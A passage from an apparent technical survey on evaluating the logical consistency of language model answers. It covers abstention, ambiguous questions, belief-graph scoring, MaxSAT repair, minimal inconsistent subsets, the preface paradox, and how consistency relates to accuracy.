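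Gu and Chen call this overcautious hedging, and some of the evidence supports them. The other 131 answers were all correct, so none of GPT-5.4's Yes answers conflicted with a No. If abstentions counted as consistent with any answer, GPT-5.4's consistency in this category would be 100%.

Their measure also requires every answer in a family to be correct, so a family with five replies of "Cannot be determined" counts as inconsistent even though the replies agree. This can explain at most five of the 40 failures, because each family includes a contrapositive and GPT-5.4 abstained on only five of those. It also abstained on 38 of the 50 double negations, 26 quantifier rewrites, 26 negation flips and 24 base questions. In at least 35 of the failed families, it answered one version correctly and claimed that another couldn't be determined. A measure that ignored correctness would still give a score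 of no more than 30%.

The result therefore shows both excess caution and inconsistency. Caution explains why the errors are all abstentions, but a model that was equally cautious about every wording would have abstained on whole families. The scoring decision also affects whether reasoning appears to improve consistency. Over all seven categories, high effort leaves GPT-5.4's family consistency at 86.6%, but without the quantifier category, it raises the score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

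Some of the abstentions might be due to a disputed assumption that "all" implies "some". In traditional logic, "all unicorns have horns" implies "some unicorns have horns". In contemporary logic, the first sentence is true and the second is false, because there are no unicorns (*Square of Opposition*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *A Syllogistic Probe*, Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 always followed the contemporary rule, and that the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B followed it much more closely than the ordinary version. If some CRTBench questions rely on inferring "some" from "all", GPT-5.4's abstentions on them could be correct. Gu and Chen don't test this explanation, and it fits poorly with their finding that abstentions are spread unevenly across supposedly equivalent rewordings.

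A tester can avoid the dispute by stating in the prompt that each class has members. *Categorical Syllogisms Revisited* (2024) found that nearly all earlier syllogism datasets assumed this without saying so, although 9 of the 24 traditionally valid forms depend on the assumption.

Reasoning models tend to make the opposite mistake on questions that really are unanswerable: they abstain too seldom. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models correctly abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Many of its test questions were school maths problems with one necessary quantity removed. Because a model could abstain too seldom on such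 problems and too often on CRTBench's, a test that allows abstention should include both answerable and unanswerable questions and report the abstention rate for each.

### Questions with more than one reading

Two different answers can each be right if the question leaves something open.

| What is missing | Question | Possible readings | More specific version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Who was the president? | Any year | Who was the US president on 1 March 2015? |
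| Reference | Who played Annie? | The film from 1982, 1999 or 2014 | Who played Annie in the 2014 film? |
| Place | When does *MasterChef Junior* start in 2018? | The US or the UK | When does it start in the US in 2018? |
| Standard for a vague word | Is a man of 1.78 metres tall? | Above average, or unusually tall | Is he taller than 1.75 metres? |

Vague words can also make a negation constraint unreliable. A respondent who says No to both "Is he tall?" and "Is he not tall?" may mean that the man is a borderline case. The more specific version of the question rules out this explanation.

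A question can be underspecified in several ways at once. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a benchmark question whose official answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City. "Championship" may refer to England's second division or to another competition, and the question doesn't specify a year or how to measure wealth.

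For an early experiment in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023), Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues used number sequences because they could list the possible rules. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is 4*x* + 3, but with 15 under another rule on their list. They asked each model for the next number in one call and the rule in another, then checked whether the rule produced that number. The answers matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Choosing at random among valid answers would have matched 8.5% to 15% of the time.

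These models therefore usually used the same reading in separate calls, but they may still have had other readings available. In text-davinci-003, the only one of the three whose token probabilities the researchers could see, the other correct continuations almost always had higher probabilities than any incorrect one. Some of the mismatches may also be plain errors, since GPT-4 gave the correct rule for only 59% of unambiguous sequences.

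Newer studies also find that models choose a reading without mentioning it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. Most could identify a majority of ambiguous questions when asked to look for them, but when asked the questions directly, they typically answered over 95% of the time and rarely requested clarification. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) tested models on translating questions into database queries. Even when a model correctly handled every specific version of an ambiguous question, it returned all the readings of the original in only 12% to 28% of cases.

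A consistent answer does not prove that a question is clear. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that standard uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions a model answered incorrectly, because the model picks one reading and answers with apparent confidence. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models filled gaps with hidden rules such as alphabetical order. A model that always applies the same hidden rule will pass a paraphrase test even when the question has no determinate answer.

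### Handling ambiguous questions

The first step is to screen the questions before testing. Two people can independently look for a second defensible answer to each one. A model can help, but its labels aren't reliable enough to use alone. Huang and colleagues' classifier flagged 16% to 53% of the questions in four benchmarks as underspecified, but its average accuracy on labelled questions was only 74%. These rates therefore need correcting for false alarms, as a judge's rates do. Most of Su and Cardie's models also tended to call clear questions ambiguous.

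The tester can then rewrite the flagged questions to specify the date, place, entity or standard, using the same details in every version. Any conflicts that remain are harder to attribute to ambiguity. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) asked six models about names with two meanings, such as Apple. The models took the intended meaning 80% of the time without a hint and 90.5% of the time with one, as in "company Apple". But when the researchers specified the meaning and asked the models to confirm facts they had given earlier, no model confirmed them all. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave that date as his birthday.

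A test that uses questions as people really ask them can keep the ambiguity and accept a set of answers. For "Who played Annie?", the actresses from the 1982 and 2014 films are both correct. If a model gives both answers, a test for contradictions should pass it, but a test of whether it keeps to one reading should fail it. The set must be complete without being too generous, because a longer list makes the test easier to pass. Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions had an average of 4.3 specific versions each.

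Asking the model to state its reading in the same reply as the answer also helps, because a later call might use a different reading. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) does something similar for financial questions by computing a correct answer for each reading and scoring the model's stated basis. The tester can check the stated reading by asking each specific version of the question in a separate call. If the model's stated reading is the 2014 film but its answer matches the one it gives for the 1982 film, either the stated reading is wrong or the model is inconsistent about the cast.

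The tester should run the original and specific versions equally often to estimate how much of the inconsistency comes from ambiguity. If 20% of the original pairs conflict and 8% of the specific ones do, the missing details account for up to 12 percentage points. The true figure may be lower, because added details can also make a question easier. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, rewriting the questions raised GPT-4o's score on one benchmark from 34.6% to 51.8%, but the model that rewrote them had seen the correct answers. People who rewrite questions for a consistency test should therefore do so without seeing the tested models' answers.

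## Scoring sets of answers and belief graphs

Suppose a model accepts three statements: "The train arrives at 8 or at 9", "The train does not arrive at 8" and "The train does not arrive at 9". Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) uses this example to show that comparing answers in pairs can miss a contradiction. A pairwise test would find no conflict and give the model a perfect score.

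Larger conflicts can be even harder to find. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that for any N ≥ 3, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims that cannot all be true, although every pair of claims is compatible. For N = 5, the example could be five guests in a house with four bedrooms, with a claim for each of the ten pairs of guests that the two sleep in different rooms. At least two guests have to share, so at least one claim is false. But if we drop any one claim, that pair can share a room and the other nine claims can all be true. A tester could therefore check every group of up to nine claims without finding the conflict.

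Song and colleagues point out that pairwise tests also raise more false alarms as sets grow. Ten answers make 45 pairs. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of compatible pairs and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one pair in 90% of consistent sets of this size.

A judge may also lower the score of a compatible pair because of what the pair implies. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, had ChatGPT rate pairs of claims from 0 (inconsistent) to 10 (consistent). Three of the claims were that the earth is flat, that flat planets have red skies, and that the earth has a blue sky. GPT-4 sometimes gave the first two only a 5, on the grounds that the earth would then have a red sky. That rating is too low because the two claims are compatible, although it hints at the conflict among all three.

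### Violated and applicable constraints

A *belief graph* is a network whose nodes are statements, each with the model's verdict, and whose links are constraints. The usual score for such a graph is the one that Kassner and colleagues used for BeliefBank, their collection of everyday rules and facts:

consistency = 1 − τ, where τ = (violated constraints) / (applicable constraints).

Suppose a model says that a poodle is a dog, is not a mammal, is an animal, is not a bird, has a tail and has no wings. The table applies five constraints, and then their contrapositives, to these answers.

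| Constraint | Applicable? | Violated? | Contrapositive | Applicable? | Violated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog → mammal | yes | yes | not mammal → not dog | yes | yes |
| dog → tail | yes | no | no tail → not dog | no | – |
| dog → not bird | yes | no | bird → not dog | no | – |
| mammal → animal | no | – | not animal → not mammal | no | – |
| bird → wings | no | – | no wings → not bird | yes | no |

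Three of the original constraints apply and the model violates one, so its score is 2/3. Counting all five constraints gives 4/5, because the two that don't apply count as passes. An all-or-nothing score, which requires every constraint to hold, gives 0. Changing a single answer, "mammal", to Yes would make the model fully consistent, because it would remove the conflict without creating another.

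Adding the contrapositives raises the number of applicable constraints to five and the number of violations to two, which lowers the score to 3/5. Neither the logic nor the model's answers have changed, so the score depends partly on how the tester writes the rules. BeliefBank has this problem too, because it lists each exclusion in both directions. A model that calls a poodle both a dog and a bird gets two violations for one conflict, while a model that calls it a dog but not a mammal gets one. A tester should write each constraint in one direction only and use the same list for every model.

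If a model always answers No, none of the five original constraints apply, because all of them have a positive "if" part. The model's score is then 0/0, which is undefined. If the tester includes the contrapositives, four constraints apply, and the model satisfies them all and scores 100%.

The measure τ comes from *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019). The paper counts groups of related examples instead of single constraints, and a group counts as violated if it breaks any constraint. The poodle example would be one violated group, so τ would be 100% instead of 33%. The paper also defines a global rate, ρ, which divides the number of violated groups by the number of all groups, whether or not a constraint applied.

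The difference between ρ and τ can be large. Li and colleagues tested BERT on the rule that contradiction is symmetric. For a model trained on all their labelled data, ρ was 18.1% and τ was 59.6%, which implies that the rule applied to only about 30% of the groups. They recommend reporting both. A model can have a low ρ just because it rarely accepts the "if" part, and τ doesn't show how often the rule applies.

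### The cheapest repair

The number of violated constraints can differ from the number of answers that must change to make the set consistent. Suppose a model answers Yes when asked whether a poodle is a bird and whether it is a dog, but No when asked whether it has wings, has a beak, has feathers or lays eggs. These answers violate five constraints, but changing the "bird" answer to No fixes them all. If another model violates five constraints that have no answers in common, it needs five changes.

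*Weighted MaxSAT* (short for maximum satisfiability) is a standard way to find the cheapest repair. For the poodle in the table, it works as follows:

1. Rewrite each constraint as an "or" statement. "If a poodle is a dog, it is a mammal" becomes "a poodle is not a dog, or it is a mammal". Give each constraint a penalty for violating it, say 1.
2. Treat the model's answers as further constraints, with the model's confidence as the penalty for changing them. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 for "dog" and 0.6 for "not a mammal".
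3. Have a solver find the combination of answers with the smallest total penalty. Six yes/no answers allow 64 combinations.
4. Compare the result with the original answers to see which ones the solver changed.

The penalty is 1 for leaving the answers unchanged, which violates the constraint, 0.9 for changing "dog" to No, and 0.6 for changing "mammal" to Yes. The solver therefore changes "mammal" to Yes. If the penalty for violating the constraint were only 0.5, the solver would leave the conflict in place. This is one reason a solver's output can score below 100%.

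Without penalties for changing answers, the solver could satisfy every rule by making every statement false. Kassner and colleagues added BeliefBank's reversed rules to discourage this. These rules also hold when everything is false, so they don't prevent it by themselves. But if the model is confident that something has a tail, the reversed rule leads to a penalty when the solver denies that it is any of the animals with tails.

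In one BeliefBank repair, the Macaw model had answered Yes both to a pine being a plant and to a pine being a vertebrate. Changing the "plant" answer would have broken other rules, including the one that trees are plants, so the solver changed the "vertebrate" answer to No.

To measure distance from consistency with MaxSAT, the tester makes the constraints unbreakable and gives every changed answer a penalty of 1. The total penalty is then the smallest number of answers that have to change, which is 1 for the poodle. This number doesn't depend on which direction the rules are written in, because a rule and its contrapositive become the same "or" statement. It also doesn't depend on confidence figures or tuned penalties. BeliefBank's penalties would be less suitable for measurement, because the researchers chose them to make the repaired answers as accurate as possible.

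*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* shows that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) faces a similar problem because it measures inconsistency by the share of relations between items that must be removed to eliminate all cycles. Its algorithm may remove more relations than necessary, so the reported score is an upper bound. In practice, solvers can find the smallest repair for moderately sized sets, including graphs with hundreds of statements.

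*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) reports both whether a set of answers is consistent and how many changes would make it so. Each test gives a model premises, such as the rules for scheduling meetings, and about five related statements to label as entailed, contradicted or unknown. When DeepSeek-R1 labelled each statement separately, without writing out its reasoning, it got 80% of the labels right, but its answers were consistent in only 56% of the sets. Restoring consistency took an average of 1.9 changes.

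That average probably leaves out the consistent sets. At 80% accuracy, a set of five answers contains one wrong answer on average. Correcting the wrong answers would make a set consistent, so the smallest possible repairs would average no more than about one change per set across all sets.

The 56% partly measures accuracy. The solver checks the answers together with the premises, so one answer that contradicts the premises makes the set inconsistent even if it agrees with all the other answers. "Unknown" adds no commitment, so a model that always answered "Unknown" would be scored as consistent on every set.

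### Minimal inconsistent subsets

A *minimal inconsistent subset* is a group of statements that cannot all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. The three train statements form such a subset. So do the poodle answers "dog" and "not a mammal", while the other four poodle answers are not part of the conflict. Researchers who work on constraint solvers call this a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, or MUS.

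*Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2023), from the same field, sets out precisely how conflicts and repairs are related. A *minimal correction subset* is a group of statements, all of which must be removed to make the rest consistent. Every correction must remove at least one statement from each minimal inconsistent subset. The minimal corrections are exactly the groups that do this and would no longer do it if any member were left out.

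To see how this works, suppose the model also accepts a fourth statement about the train:

- A: the train arrives at 8 or at 9
- B: it does not arrive at 8
- C: it does not arrive at 9
- D: it arrives at 9

The minimal inconsistent subsets are {A, B, C} and {C, D}. C belongs to both, so removing it is enough to restore consistency. The other minimal corrections are {A, D} and {B, D}. They are larger than {C}, but still minimal because putting either statement back would make the set inconsistent again. For yes/no answers, removing the statements in a minimal correction amounts to flipping their answers, so the smallest correction is the same size as the MaxSAT distance.

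The smallest repair may not be the right one, so none of this shows that C is false. If the train arrives at 9, C is the only false statement. But if it arrives at 10, C is true and both A and D are false.

A subset can also have a single member if the premises alone rule out an answer. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example with the subsets {4} and {1, 2, 3}, where every repair must remove statement 4 and one of the other three. Listing single-member subsets separately would show how much of the inconsistency in the tests by Salla and colleagues comes from individual answers that contradict the premises.

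A simple way to find a minimal inconsistent subset is to remove one statement at a time. If the rest is still inconsistent, the tester leaves the statement out, and otherwise puts it back. After the tester has tried every statement, the remaining ones form the subset. This takes 30 checks for 30 statements. QuickXplain, a method that repeatedly splits the set in half, often needs fewer, since the number of checks grows with k log n for a conflict of k statements among n. Comparing all pairs would take 435 checks and could still miss a conflict among three statements.

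The number of minimal inconsistent subsets is a poor substitute for the distance because the subsets can overlap, so removing one claim can resolve several of them. One group of test sets built by He and colleagues averaged 4.77 minimal inconsistent subsets per set, but removing an average of 4.01 claims was enough to resolve them.

### ConCoRD, REFLEX and what a repair describes

Two systems from 2022 and 2023 built belief graphs automatically and used MaxSAT to repair them. ConCoRD, by Mitchell and colleagues, collects one or more candidate answers to each question, along with the language model's probability for each. An inference model then estimates whether each pair of answers is compatible. The solver chooses one answer per question, balancing the language model's probabilities against the compatibility estimates.

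For example, suppose a model is asked for the capitals of Georgia and Afghanistan. It gives "Tbilisi" a probability of 0.9 for Georgia, and for Afghanistan it gives "Tbilisi" 0.6 and "Kabul" 0.4. The inference model is 90% confident that the two Tbilisi answers contradict each other. ConCoRD scores a set of answers by multiplying their odds, p/(1 − p), and then multiplying by 1 minus the inference model's confidence for each relation the set violates. Answering Tbilisi twice scores 9 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.35, while answering Kabul for Afghanistan scores 9 × 0.67 = 6, so ConCoRD picks Kabul. A setting, β, controls how much weight the model's own probabilities get, from 0, where only the relations count, to 1, where only the probabilities count.

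ConCoRD's relations link only two answers at a time, but the conflict about the sparrow's feet depends on a third statement. "A bird has feet" implies "a sparrow has feet" only if a sparrow is a bird. The inference model has to supply that premise itself, so it would link the two answers even if the tested model had answered that sparrows are not birds. Some of the conflicts ConCoRD finds may therefore be between the tested model's answers and the inference model's premises.

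Mitchell and colleagues also found that a belief that implies many statements is easy to overturn. If the model rejects a few of them, the penalties add up, and the solver may reject the belief even though the model accepts most of what it implies. They reduced this effect by giving extra credit when the model accepts both the belief and the implied statement.

REFLEX, by Kassner and colleagues, builds its graph from premises and rules that the model itself generates and then evaluates. For each option of a multiple-choice question, the model generates supporting premises, then premises that support those. REFLEX also adds the negation of every statement, with a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. It adds further rules that at least one option must be correct, and preferably only one. The graphs average over 350 nodes per question.

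In one case, the model answered that giraffes and spiders both give live birth, with higher confidence for spiders. Its other beliefs included that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. The repaired graph kept the answer about giraffes and rejected the one about spiders.

| System | Test | Consistency before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank with solver | Macaw large | 72.5 → 96.0 | 69.3 → 85.8 (F1) |
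| ConCoRD | Macaw large | 83.5 → 92.0 | 83.1 → 91.4 (F1) |
| ConCoRD | Macaw 3B | 87.1 → 94.7 | 85.5 → 93.1 (F1) |
| REFLEX | EntailmentBank | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| REFLEX | OBQA | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
| REFLEX | QuaRTz | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

The repairs raised consistency every time, but REFLEX had almost no effect on accuracy. Both studies used facts and rules from BeliefBank, but their "before" scores for the large Macaw model differ by 11 points, possibly because they used different numbers of constraints (2,612 and 4,060). Values of 1 − τ from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

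After the repair, REFLEX discards any rules that still conflict with the revised answers. A score based on the remaining rules would always be 100%, so the figures in the table must include the discarded ones. A tester who reports consistency after a repair should use the original list of constraints.

The scores after repair describe the whole system, including the solver. None of these repairs changes the model's weights, so the model would still say that spiders give live birth if asked directly. Kassner and colleagues describe REFLEX's graphs as faithful explanations of the overall system's answers, and make no claim about the model's internal reasoning. In a newer system, Salla and colleagues found that 56% of the sets of answers DeepSeek-R1 gave on its own were consistent, and that adding a solver and a repair step raised the share to 94%.

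### Judging a whole set at once

A solver needs statements in logical form, but a trained model can judge a set of sentences directly. SC-Energy, by Song and colleagues, is a small model based on RoBERTa that reads a set of sentences and outputs one number, the set's *energy*. It is trained to give inconsistent sets higher energy than consistent ones, by at least a fixed margin. Sets with energy above a chosen threshold are then classified as inconsistent.

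The researchers tested it on two datasets. Set-LConVQA contains questions and answers about objects, such as what colour a desk is, and every inconsistent set includes a pair of conflicting answers. Set-SNLI contains sets of sentences like the ones about the train, and some conflicts appear only when the model considers three or more sentences together. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the consistent and inconsistent classes.

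| Method | Set-LConVQA | Set-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always "inconsistent" | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| GPT-4o, pair by pair | 0.566 | 0.493 |
| GPT-4o, whole set | 0.926 | 0.710 |
| SC-Energy, trained on both | 0.969 | 0.941 |
| SC-Energy, trained on Set-LConVQA only | 0.987 | 0.432 |
| SC-Energy, trained on Set-SNLI only | 0.508 | 0.981 |

GPT-4o did better on both datasets when it was given the whole set. SC-Energy did better still, but only on the kind of data it was trained on. After training on Set-LConVQA alone, it did hardly better on Set-SNLI than a method that calls every set inconsistent. On sets of GPT-4o's answers to questions about cause and effect, SC-Energy judged 68.7% correctly, compared with 59.9% when GPT-4o checked its own answers, but SC-Energy recognised only 54.8% of the inconsistent sets. A tester would therefore need to retrain SC-Energy, or at least validate it, on answers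 from the test itself.

SC-Energy can also locate the statements responsible for a conflict. In 92.3% of cases on larger Set-LConVQA sets, it identified exactly the statements whose removal restores consistency, compared with 73.4% for GPT-4o. One set has two answers that the desk is brown and one that it is pink. Removing the pink answer resolves the conflict, but if the desk really is pink, this removes the true answer and leaves two false ones.

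Newer models can still struggle to remove contradictions from a long list of claims in one step. He et al. gave models sets of 24 to 32 claims, made from the fact-checking dataset VitaminC, and asked for the largest subset that could all be true. Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57.4% of the claims it should have kept. Their method, QXR, kept 96.8% by using the same model only to judge whether groups of claims were consistent and using QuickXplain to search for minimal conflicts.

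The direct request worked slightly better for this model on sets from another dataset, FEVER (98.4% against 95.8%), so the extra calls aren't always worthwhile. The VitaminC conflicts were all between two claims, so those results don't show how well QXR finds conflicts that need three or more.

### The effect of set size

All-or-nothing scores fall as sets grow, even if the individual answers are equally good. If each answer is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all answers are right in 90% of sets of five, 67% of sets of 20 and 13% of sets of 100. These figures are lower limits for the share of consistent sets, because if the constraints are true, a set with no wrong answers is always consistent, and a set with some wrong answers may be too.

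DeepSeek-R1 answered 80% of questions correctly, and 56% of its sets of five answers were consistent. If its errors had been independent, all five answers would have been right in only 33% of sets. Having the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 84% and consistency to 60%. Taking the majority answer from 20 such attempts raised these figures only to 86% and 63%, so most of the inconsistency was not due to sampling noise.

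The share of sets without errors also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 500 answers are divided into 100 sets of five, and 10 answers are wrong. If each wrong answer is in a different set, 90% of the sets have no errors, but if all 10 are in just two sets, 98% have none.

For questions about images, Mitchell and colleagues used an even stricter all-or-nothing score, *perfect consistency*, which counts a group as consistent only if every answer in it is correct. The image model ViLT answered 78.4% of the questions correctly but had perfect consistency in only 48.9% of the groups. The researchers acknowledge that the score wrongly treats a group of incorrect but compatible answers as inconsistent. They still considered it a useful approximation because the dataset was designed so that any wrong answer should conflict with another answer.

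To compare models, a tester should use sets of the same size or report results separately for each size. The smallest number of changes per 100 answers needed to make a set consistent depends less on set size than an all-or-nothing score does. If 2% of the answers are wrong, correcting them would make the set consistent, so this number cannot exceed two, however large the set is.

### The preface paradox

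For large sets, full consistency may not be the right goal. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who has good reason to believe every statement in a book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the statements in the book and the one in the preface cannot all be true.

Suppose the book has 100 independent statements, and the author gives each a probability of 0.95. The probability that they are all true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the author should be about 99.4% sure that at least one is false. If a "belief" is any statement to which the author gives a probability of at least 0.95, the author has 101 beliefs that cannot all be true. They form a single minimal inconsistent subset, since removing any one of them makes the rest compatible.

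A MaxSAT repair would lower the expected number of this author's true beliefs from 96.0 to 95.1 out of 101. It would deny one of the 100 statements, because that gives up a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.994 for denying the preface. The choice of statement would be arbitrary, and the denied statement would still be 95% likely to be true.

Philosophers disagree about when inconsistent beliefs can be rational. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) accepts that they can be and proposes criteria for when a person may reasonably keep them. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991) argues that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements only if they don't know it is inconsistent. On that view, the author in the preface paradox has to give up at least one belief after recognizing the inconsistency.

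The paradox doesn't justify the conflict about the poodle. If k statements cannot all be true, at most k − 1 of them are true, so coherent probabilities for them add up to at most k − 1 and average at most (k − 1)/k. This limit is 0.5 for two statements, 0.67 for three, 0.95 for 20 and 0.99 for 101. A model therefore cannot coherently be 95% sure both that a poodle is a dog and that it is not a mammal, given that all dogs are mammals.

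Forcing yes/no answers can make a model with coherent probabilities contradict itself on as few as three statements. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a train arriving at 8, at 9 or at some other time. It should then assign a probability of 2/3 to each of the statements "8 or 9", "not 8" and "not 9". If it has to answer yes or no to each, it will answer yes three times, but the three statements can't all be true.

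One reply to the paradox is to score probabilities instead of yes/no beliefs. The train probabilities add up to exactly 2, the maximum for three statements that cannot all be true, so they pass. A model that gave each statement 0.9 would exceed the limit by 0.7.

Scoring probabilities avoids penalising reasonable uncertainty, but it is a weak test for large sets. If a model gives 0.95 to each of 100 statements, it can give "all 100 are true" any probability from 0 to 0.95 without being inconsistent. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.6%, but this is valid only if the statements are independent, and many of them might depend on the same source. If the tester needs yes/no answers, the prompt can ask the model to say Yes only when it is at least 95% sure. Coherent probabilities then cannot produce a contradiction among fewer than 20 Yes answers.

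## Consistent but wrong, accurate but inconsistent

The ParaRel paraphrase test includes a baseline that always gives a factual relation's most common answer. This baseline is perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate. Ranking by consistency alone would place it above BERT-large, the most consistent model that Elazar and colleagues tested in 2021, which was 61.1% consistent and 48.1% accurate.

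BERT-large's answers include all four combinations of consistency and correctness. The table counts a set of answers as correct if the answer to the first wording is correct.

| Combination | Question | Answers to three wordings | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and correct | Capital of Wales | Cardiff, Cardiff, Cardiff | Cardiff |
| Consistent but wrong | Maker of Yahoo! Messenger | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | Yahoo |
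| Correct but inconsistent | Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | Amsterdam |
| Inconsistent and wrong | Developer of iCloud | Microsoft, Google, Sony | Apple |

A tester cannot tell the first row from the second without an answer key, or the first from the third with an accuracy test that uses only one wording.

BERT-large was right on at least one wording for 65.7% of the facts, but right on every wording for only 29.5%. It got 36.2% of the facts right on some wordings and wrong on others. On the stricter measure, it beat the baseline by only 6.4 percentage points.

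Training a model to be consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give matching outputs for paraphrases. When they combined this with ordinary fill-in-the-blank training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the ordinary training, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%, below the baseline's 24.4% on the same factual relations.

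### What each score implies about the other

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. So if a share c of pairs contradict, and every answer appears in the same number of pairs, at least c/2 of the answers are wrong. BERT-large gave different answers in 38.9% of pairs, so at least 19.5% of its answers were wrong. The true figure was probably much higher, since the model got 51.9% wrong on the wording used to measure accuracy. For constraints that link three answers, such as transitivity, a violation guarantees only that at least one of the three is wrong, so the minimum error rate is c/3.

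Even a perfect consistency score does not guarantee that any answer is correct. Suppose a model answers paraphrased yes/no questions with 90% accuracy, and we reverse every answer. Accuracy falls to 10%, but the consistency score doesn't change because the same pairs of answers still agree.

Accuracy limits inconsistency. With two wordings per question, each wrong answer can make at most one pair contradict. If accuracy over both wordings is A, at most 2(1 − A) of the pairs can contradict, so consistency is at least 2A − 1. A model with 95% accuracy must be at least 90% consistent, and one with 80% accuracy at least 60%. At 50% accuracy or below, this limit disappears.

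### The chance of getting the same credit

Srikanth and colleagues measure how often a model would get the same credit if someone had worded the question differently. Their score, P_C, is the probability that the model is right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, P_C is the average over all problems of

θ² + (1 − θ)².

Suppose a model is 80% accurate on problems with five wordings each. There are several ways this could happen:

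- It gets every wording right on 80% of the problems and every wording wrong on the rest, so P_C is 1.
- It gets four of the five wordings right on every problem, so P_C is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- It gets every wording right on half the problems and three of five on the other half, so P_C is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.76.

In general, P_C equals A² + (1 − A)² plus twice the variance of θ between problems. It is therefore lowest when θ is the same for every problem, and at 80% accuracy it must lie between 0.68 and 1.

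The minimum of 0.68 is higher than the earlier 0.60 because the two calculations assume different ways of sampling. The formula for P_C draws two wordings independently from one pool, so it sometimes draws the same wording twice, and a wording always agrees with itself. If a model gets four of five wordings right, 17 of the 25 possible draws agree, but only 6 of the 10 pairs of different wordings do. This gap shrinks as the pool grows, so the 0.68 minimum suits a claim about the many ways people might word a question. The 0.60 minimum is for a test with two fixed wordings. When there are only a few wordings, the tester should compare only different ones, because comparing a wording with itself inflates the score.

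P_C also treats all wrong answers as the same. This makes no difference for the two-option tasks Srikanth and colleagues used, but in a test with more options, BERT-large's three wrong answers about iCloud would count as agreement.

Because the minimum rises with accuracy, a more accurate model can have a higher P_C without being any less sensitive to wording. Srikanth and colleagues correct for this by calculating the share of the variance in correctness that comes from wording, which equals

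(1 − P_C) / [2A(1 − A)].

The share is 0 if wording never matters and 1 if P_C is at its minimum. The table applies the formula to the published scores for four older models. The models had to judge whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely.

| Model | Accuracy | Lowest possible P_C | P_C | Share of variance from wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6% | 50.1% | 80.9% | 38% |
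| GPT-3 Curie | 51.3% | 50.0% | 88.0% | 24% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 80.5% | 68.6% | 84.1% | 51% |
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 73.9% | 90.1% | 38% |

RoBERTa's P_C is 9 points higher than that of the bag-of-words model, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. But wording accounts for the same share of the variance in both models, so RoBERTa's advantage comes from its accuracy. Wording accounts for the smallest share in GPT-3 Curie, although that model is hardly more accurate than guessing. On another of the four datasets, the bag-of-words model has a P_C of 100% and an accuracy of 52.4%, which is what a model that always picks the same option would get.

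### Scores that require every answer to be right

CRTBench's *family consistency* requires all five answers in a family to be correct, so it measures accuracy on whichever version the model handles worst. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right but answered all five versions correctly in only 60.3% of the families.

The 98.9% accuracy that Gu and Chen contrast with consistency covers only one version of each question, the easiest one for this model. Their scores for the separate reformulations imply that GPT-5.4-mini answered about 91% of all 1,750 questions correctly. If errors at that rate were independent, about 62% of families (0.91⁵) would contain no errors. Family consistency is about as low as we would expect from the model's overall accuracy.

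The model is still inconsistent. It failed 139 families but got only four base questions wrong, so in at least 135 of the failed families it answered the base question correctly and a reformulation incorrectly. A less accurate model could get the same score by getting whole families wrong.

Scores like these are better for ruling out lucky guesses. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that the chance of guessing correctly among five options ten times out of ten is about one in ten million.

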